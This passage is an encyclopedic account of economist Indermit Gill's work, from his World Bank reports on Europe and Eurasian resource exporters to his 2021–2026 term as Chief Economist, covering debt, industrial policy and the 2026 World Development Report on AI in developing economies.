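Foreign money could also do damage. Greece and Portugal borrowed heavily and grew until about 2001, but afterwards much of the money did not go into productive investment. Output per worker in southern Europe fell by about 1 percent a year in the 2000s, when it needed to rise by 3 or 4 percent for the region to stay competitive. The overview blamed high taxes, cumbersome regulation and the many tiny firms ill suited to a continental market. It called for more careful budgets and bank regulation during booms.

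### Work, government and innovation

Gill and Raiser thought that trade and finance needed the fewest changes, innovation somewhat more, and work and government the most. Men in France, Hungary, Poland and Turkey were retiring more than eight years earlier than in the mid-1960s, while people were living longer. By 2007 a Frenchman could expect to draw a pension for 15 more years than in 1965. Without changes in employment, pensions and immigration, Europe's labour force would shrink from 325 million to 275 million over five decades. Even raising the retirement age by ten years everywhere would barely increase the labour force. Gill accepted that Europeans could work shorter weeks and take longer holidays, but said governments could not balance their budgets if people also worked fewer years.

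Government spending as a share of national output was about 10 percentage points higher in Europe than elsewhere, and almost all of the difference went to pensions, unemployment insurance and other social protection. The Bank estimated that an increase of that size lowers annual growth by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, about a third of the long-term rate in Europe's advanced economies. Yet Denmark and Sweden, which have some of the largest governments in Europe, were among its most successful economies. Size alone cannot be the problem, and the Bank allowed for this by recommending that governments become either more efficient or smaller.

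From 1995 to 2009, output per worker grew by 1.6 percent a year in the United States and 1 percent in the fifteen older members of the European Union. One reason was that Europe had few young companies at the technological frontier. Firms founded after 1975 did more than a third of American research and development but less than a fifteenth of Europe's. Europe's young firms spent as intensively on research as their American counterparts. Gill and Raiser therefore advised governments to stop fixating on targets for public research spending and to work on competition, links between universities and business, and a single market for services. Eastern Europe could still gain more by adopting existing technology, an approach close to "infusion" in the later 3i strategy.

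In a later essay for OpenMind, a website of the Spanish bank BBVA, they wrote that the structural weaknesses they had diagnosed did not fully explain why the debt crisis had lasted so long in parts of Europe. They added that one also had to consider monetary factors, specifically how the euro zone worked.

### What oil exporters should diversify

Gill's other main report from this post, *Diversified Development* (Gill, Izvorski and colleagues, 2014), covered the twelve former Soviet countries that the Bank calls Eurasia. It noted that six resource-rich economies accounted for about 85 percent of the region's output. Their governments worried about depending on oil, gas and metals, and the usual advice was to develop other exports.

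The four main authors disagreed with making diversification the goal. Laura Tuck, the Bank's vice president for the region, said in a press release (World Bank, 2014) that diversifying exports or production "may be neither necessary nor sufficient for development". A government can use oil money to subsidise a car factory and get a new export, but if the factory survives only on the subsidy, the country still depends on oil.

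Gill and his colleagues proposed that governments look at what a country owns as well as what it sells. Its assets are natural resources, built capital such as roads and schools, and institutions. Pumping oil uses up one asset, so the proceeds should build up the others. According to the World Bank, the region had added more in productive assets since the mid-2000s than it had used up in mineral wealth. But the study found that the countries had plenty of schools and hospitals and lagged in the quality of education and health care, the Tajik news agency Asia-Plus (2014) reported. They were also weak at managing volatile oil and gas revenues. Gill and his colleagues thought these less tangible assets separated successful resource exporters from failures, and that any new exports would be a result of development.

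The price of oil more than halved within a year of publication. The fall supported the case for institutions that save money in good years, but it also showed why governments want to export something besides oil. The geographers' objection also applies here, because officials who profit from controlling oil revenue have little reason to create institutions that would restrain them.

### Duke, Africa and an early article on AI

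As director for development policy from 2013 to 2016, Gill wrote the 2015 retrospective with Kharas and co-wrote a paper on making China's urbanisation "quick, kind and clean".

At Duke he directed the Center for International Development until 2018 and was a professor of the practice of public policy until 2021. He was also a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution. In 2017 he co-wrote an article in *The Lancet Global Health* on how countries could jointly pay to prepare for epidemics.

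In March 2019 Gill and his co-authors issued four Duke working papers on Africa. "Has Africa Missed the Bus?" disputed what its subtitle called a "confusing consensus" about the continent's growth. Another examined whether slow-growing African countries could remain solvent or were heading for a new debt crisis. The other two covered Africa's relations with India and with China, which they described as the region's biggest investor. Debt became a much larger part of his work after he returned to the Bank.

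Gill turned to artificial intelligence in *Whoever leads in artificial intelligence in 2030 will rule the world*, which Brookings published in January 2020. He treated AI as the fourth general-purpose technology, after the steam engine, electricity and information technology. Steam took about 80 years to go from invention to widespread use, electricity about 40 and information technology about 20, so he expected AI to take about 10. He argued that countries cannot skip such a technology, since computers need electricity and firms need the habits they learned from earlier machines. He also expected automation to shift income from workers to owners of capital more than to cause mass unemployment.

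A leading country would therefore need large investments, businesses that adapt quickly, and taxes and benefits that spread the gains. Gill thought China had the advantage in investment, the United States in business and Western Europe in redistribution. He thought the United States was most likely to lead, provided it restored competition in technology, finance, health and education and moved enough of the tax burden from labour to capital.

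The ten-year estimate is extrapolated from only three earlier technologies, and Gill acknowledged that such lags are hard to measure. His prediction that the winner would dominate until 2100 is harder to defend, because if new technologies spread faster each time, rivals should also get their next chance to catch up sooner. In *Golden Growth* in 2012, Gill had treated the cost of Europe's welfare states as a drag on growth, but in the article eight years later he counted their ability to reduce inequality as an advantage in the competition over AI.

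## Vice President and Chief Economist, 2021 to 2026

Gill returned to the World Bank on 1 June 2021 as Vice President for Equitable Growth, Finance and Institutions. David Malpass, then the Bank's president, had announced the appointment on 11 March. In the press release (World Bank, 2021), Malpass praised Gill's practical experience with the problems countries faced as they came out of the pandemic, listing debt first.

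Carmen Reinhart, the Chief Economist at the time, was on leave from Harvard and returned there on 1 July 2022. On 21 July the Bank named Gill to succeed her from 1 September, as Central Banking's *People* reported. In India, Mishra's *World Bank appoints Indian national Indermit Gill as chief economist* noted that Gill would be the second Indian in the post, after Kaushik Basu. The Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the Bank and the IMF, was less welcoming. Its *World Bank appoints Indermit Gill as new chief economist* remarked that the 2009 World Development Report "has had its critics" and that people were calling on the Bank to give up its market-led approach.

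Gill kept to that approach. In *Rebalancing and Reform featuring Indermit Gill* (2025), an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS, he said that countries had moved too far from the "Washington consensus". This standard advice of the 1990s favoured careful budgets, low inflation, open trade and a leading role for private firms.

### A lost decade

Gill told OMFIF that when he returned to the Bank, its rich shareholders were pleased with its work on climate change and its poorest with having more cheap money. The emerging markets in between, home to about 70 percent of the world's people, thought the Bank was doing too little for them. Gill's staff studied these countries' prospects and concluded that the complaint had merit.

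The main evidence was a fall in potential growth, the rate an economy can sustain when it makes full use of its workers and capital without driving up inflation. In developing economies it was about 6 percent a year in the 2000s and 5 percent in the 2010s, and the Bank projected about 4 percent for the 2020s if things went well. Output doubles in 12 years at 6 percent growth, but takes 18 years at 4 percent.

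In the CSIS interview, Gill gave several reasons for the decline. East Asia's workforce was ageing. Each dollar of investment was producing less growth than before, and many countries had failed to make up for this by becoming more efficient. He and Kharas had described this problem in 2007. Governments had also borrowed too much while interest rates were low, and heavily indebted countries attract little investment.

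China and India raise the average growth rate of developing economies. It was 5.2 percent a year from 2010 to 2019, but only 3.2 percent without those two countries. For 2026, Gill expected 3.6 percent with them and 2.6 percent without.

In January 2024 Gill warned that the 2020s could become a wasted decade. By June 2026 he was almost certain, writing in the World Bank's *Three trends that could unlock a golden decade for developing economies* that, "barring a miracle", the 2020s would be a lost decade for dozens of countries. Nearly half of all developing economies had failed to narrow the income gap with the richest countries since 2019, and a quarter of them would be poorer at the end of 2026 than before the pandemic. These figures count every country equally, whatever its population. Because India has kept growing fast, the average person in the developing world has fared better than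 the average country.

A war in the Middle East had meanwhile disrupted oil shipments. In June the Bank forecast that the world economy would grow by 2.5 percent in 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'* (2026). The Bank also described a severe scenario, with long energy disruptions and financial stress, in which growth would fall to 1.3 percent. In July Gill warned that the world was only months away from this worst case, in which inflation would reach 4.5 percent, and that some countries might need debt relief, as the Chinese financial website 金融界 reported in *世界银行首席经济学家吉尔* (2026).

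Two months later the Bank's economists sounded calmer. On 28 September, Ayhan Kose, the deputy chief economist, and two colleagues reported in the Bank's *The global economy has been resilient* that forecasters expected growth of about 2.6 percent in 2026, only 0.1 percentage points less than they had expected in January. Energy markets had adjusted quickly, governments had responded, and investment in AI was strong. But the conflict had flared up again, oil was back near its highest price of the year, and borrowing costs were rising. Gill's "months" looks too pessimistic on these figures, though the conditions for the severe scenario remained.

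Gill also thought the Bank's rich shareholders had pushed poorer countries too hard on climate change. He told OMFIF that most developing countries should put protection against climate damage ahead of cutting emissions, with no more than ten exceptions. He criticised a report for the G20, the group of large economies, that called for an extra $3 trillion a year for climate and development. Developing countries would have had to find $2 trillion of it themselves, and about $2 trillion of the total would have gone to cutting emissions.

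### Hidden loans and missing creditors

In April 2023 Gill blamed much of the trouble in the world economy on rich countries' policy mistakes, which then hurt poorer countries (Gold 2023, *Rich countries worsening the debt crisis*). By 2026 he spread the blame for debt more widely, among borrowers, lenders, the IMF and the Bank itself. He told OMFIF that central banks in developing countries had become much better at their work, but finance ministries had not kept up. Even countries that could get cheap loans from the Bank also tended to borrow too much on the markets.

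Part of the problem is that nobody knows how much some governments owe. Gill said that many lenders, including China and private creditors around the world, do not want their loans to governments made public. The Bank often discovers the full amount only when a country gets into trouble, as it did with Mozambique and Senegal. A new lender who cannot see the old loans cannot judge whether the country can repay, and creditors negotiating debt relief cannot tell whether someone else is getting a better deal.

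The Bank and the IMF use a joint framework to assess whether low-income countries can carry their debts. Gill called it "no longer fit for purpose". Many of these countries now borrow from bondholders, domestic lenders, and governments outside the Paris Club, a group of mostly Western creditor governments that negotiate together. He wanted the two institutions to assess nearly all low-income and lower-middle-income countries the way they assess countries that regularly borrow on the markets. This was partly self-criticism, since he had by then run the Bank's research arm for almost four years.

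Gill also complained that private creditors stayed out of debt relief. In 2020 the G20 let the poorest countries postpone payments on debts owed to its member governments. Malpass had proposed the scheme and intended it to cover private lenders too, but they did not take part. Gill called their absence the "original sin" and said that the G20's later Common Framework for restructuring debts had the same fault.

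Suppose a government owes $100 million this year to other governments and $100 million to bondholders, but has only $120 million. If the other governments postpone all the payments due to them, the bondholders get their $100 million and $20 million is left for schools and clinics. If both groups postpone half, $20 million is still left, but they share the cost. Creditor governments have less reason to offer relief if they expect it to go to bondholders.

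Private lenders can reply that a country that stops paying its bondholders may struggle to borrow again, and that investors who expect forced losses will charge higher interest from the start. This is a good argument when a country is only short of cash for a year or two, but much weaker when it can never repay in full, because delaying the losses usually makes them bigger.

### Industrial policy and business rankings

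For decades the Bank generally advised against industrial policy, in which governments promote particular industries. Gill had its economists look at the evidence again, and they "came out at a very different place" than they had expected, he told OMFIF.

His new position kept much of the old one. Governments often do well to supply something that firms lack, such as an industrial park, but trade restrictions and subsidies go wrong more often. Gill thought governments should generally avoid keeping their currency artificially cheap or setting different exchange rates for different transactions. *An East Asian Renaissance* had been more tolerant of cheap currencies at an early stage of development. In the CSIS interview, Gill said that the strategy had done little harm when small economies such as South Korea and Taiwan used it, but that China was big enough to unbalance world trade and that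 the IMF should have objected.

Gill used Indonesia's nickel as a warning. He thought it reasonable that the country wanted to process its ore at home instead of exporting it. But he argued that cheap nickel also kept weak firms in business in the industries that use it, chiefly steel, and so lowered productivity across a large sector. He called this "the modern resource curse". *Diversified Development* makes a similar argument about car factories that survive on oil money. Indonesia may still have gained if the workers would otherwise have had even less productive jobs, a possibility the nickel argument leaves open.

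As Chief Economist, Gill also oversaw the replacement of *Doing Business*, the Bank's best-known and most disputed ranking, which compared countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Eastern Eye's *Indian American Indermit Gill to retire from World Bank* called the replacement a "high-stakes overhaul". The Bank had cancelled *Doing Business* on 16 September 2021, after investigations into irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. Gill was a vice president by then but did not yet run the research arm.

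The successor, *Business Ready*, first came out in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. *Doing Business* had given each country one overall rank, which a government could improve by changing a few laws on paper. *Business Ready* scores a country separately on its regulations, on the public services that support them and on how easily firms can comply in practice, and it draws on surveys of firms as well as expert opinion. This makes the results harder to manipulate, but ministers can no longer boast of rising in an overall ranking, which was much of the reason governments had paid attention.

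### The Promise of Artificial Intelligence

Gill's last World Development Report took two years instead of the usual one because there was too little evidence on AI in developing countries when work began. Gaurav Nayyar directed it, and the Bank published it on 4 August 2026. *World Development Report 2026* argues that AI could help most where expertise is scarce. A country needs decades to train enough radiologists, but a nurse with the right software may be able to do some of their screening now.

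The team particularly emphasised "small AI". The term can mean a model small enough to run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection. It can also mean a tool with one narrow job, such as recognising a crop disease. Such a tool may rely on a large model in a distant data centre, which people reach by voice call or text message from a basic phone.

Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did. In Ghana, pupils used Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message, for two half-hour sessions a week. Over eight months they gained nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about $5 per pupil. Few tools have such evidence. Nayyar's team found that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of their care. In Bangladesh, an algorithm that used mobile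 phone data was worse than traditional methods at identifying poor households.

The team recommended that countries adopt AI, adapt it and then advance it. Adopting existing tools is the cheapest way to begin. But a medical tool trained on data from rich countries ordered far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria, and eye-screening software rejected more than a fifth of nurses' pictures because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. The team therefore expected the biggest gains from adapting AI to local languages, data and equipment. Advancing means building the most powerful models, which few countries can afford. Five American companies expected to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. The advice resembles the 3i strategy, which put infusion before innovation.

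Even adopting AI requires electricity and an internet connection. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable power, and more than two-thirds lack reliable internet. Of the 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by June 2026. In his foreword, Gill added that countries should buy from several foreign suppliers and insist that the products work together, so that they can replace one supplier without rebuilding the whole system.

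The table combines the job figures from the World Bank press release *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) with the growth estimates from the report itself.

| | Developing economies | Rich economies |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that generative AI could automate | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Jobs that AI could make more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |
| Potential growth per year in the 2020s without the AI boost | 4.1% | 1.2% |
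| Potential growth per year, most optimistic AI estimate | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Nayyar told The National (2026) that fewer jobs are at risk in developing economies because many more people there do manual work. Gill gives different numbers in his foreword, writing that AI could automate less than a tenth of jobs in developing economies and "more than a third" in rich ones. The second figure does not fit the rest of the report, where the jobs that AI could automate and those it could improve together make up only 32.9 percent of jobs in rich countries.

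Gill went further than Nayyar's team. He told OMFIF that outside the countries with giant AI companies, AI would probably help skilled workers more than replace them in at least 90 percent of the economy. The job figures support his view that AI will replace few workers in developing countries. They give much less support to the claim that it will help most of them, since about 79 percent of jobs are in neither the group AI could replace nor the group it could help.

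A story Gill told in the CSIS interview also points the other way. Indian businesspeople had told him that when an online food order needs human help, it costs an extra 70 rupees, most of which goes to an Indian graduate. AI could cut that to 7 or 10 rupees, but India would lose the graduate's job and the money would go to a British company.

Gill said that electricity had added about one percentage point to annual growth and information technology about half a point. Early estimates for AI fell between the two. The report's most optimistic estimate is that AI adds 0.8 points in developing economies, which is within that range, but 2.4 points in rich ones, more than twice the effect of electricity. Gill also expected many of the gains to come only in the 2030s, which is easier to believe than the report's estimate for the 2020s because so little of the decade is left.

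The best objection to the optimism is that, by the same growth estimates, AI would make poorer countries richer but slow their convergence with rich ones. Convergence had been the central concern of Gill's work since 2007. Without the AI boost, developing economies would grow 2.9 percentage points a year faster than rich ones. In the most optimistic case, their lead would shrink to 1.3 points. If these rates lasted, the output of developing economies would take about 56 years to double relative to that of rich economies, instead of about 25.

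Nayyar's team attributed about two-thirds of the gap in productivity gains to faster adoption in rich countries, so governments could narrow the gap. By April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had taken up ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries.

A background study by the Bank and the International Labour Organization, covering 135 countries, found that AI may disrupt developing economies before it raises their productivity, according to Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs*. Call centres already have the computers and connections they need to replace staff with AI, but many of the clinics and farms that could benefit from it lack them. On one large freelance platform, work outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025, though other studies have found no effect on outsourcing,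 or even an increase. Gill acknowledged in his foreword that AI could close off a route into the middle class, but he thought that forgoing it would harm poorer countries more.

### Retirement and succession

Ajay Banga, Malpass's successor as president, told staff in a memo on 14 May 2026 that Gill would retire at the end of August, Shalal of Reuters reported. Banga credited Gill with work on debt transparency, sustainability and restructuring, according to The American Bazaar's *World Bank chief economist Indermit Gill to retire in August* (2026).

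Gill gave a long interview to OMFIF in July and another to the news organisation Devex shortly before leaving the Bank. *Indermit Gill’s Parting Thoughts as He Exits the World Bank* (Chase-Lubitz and Saldinger, 2026) introduced the Devex interview. OMFIF's *‘Get the fundamentals right’* summarised his advice to young economists from developing countries. He told them to be wary of applying rich countries' debates about climate change and AI to their own economies, and to remember careful budgets, low inflation, openness and good conditions for small and medium-sized firms.

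On 16 September the World Bank (2026) announced that Michael Kremer of the University of Chicago would succeed Gill. Kremer shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics with Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee for their experimental approach to reducing poverty (Ghanaian Times, *World Bank names Nobel laureate as chief economist*, 2026). Such experiments often use lotteries like those Dar and Gill had recommended for testing retraining. Kremer had also sat on the academic advisory committee for Gill's report on AI. He took over on 1 October, shortly before the annual meetings of the Bank and the IMF in Bangkok.
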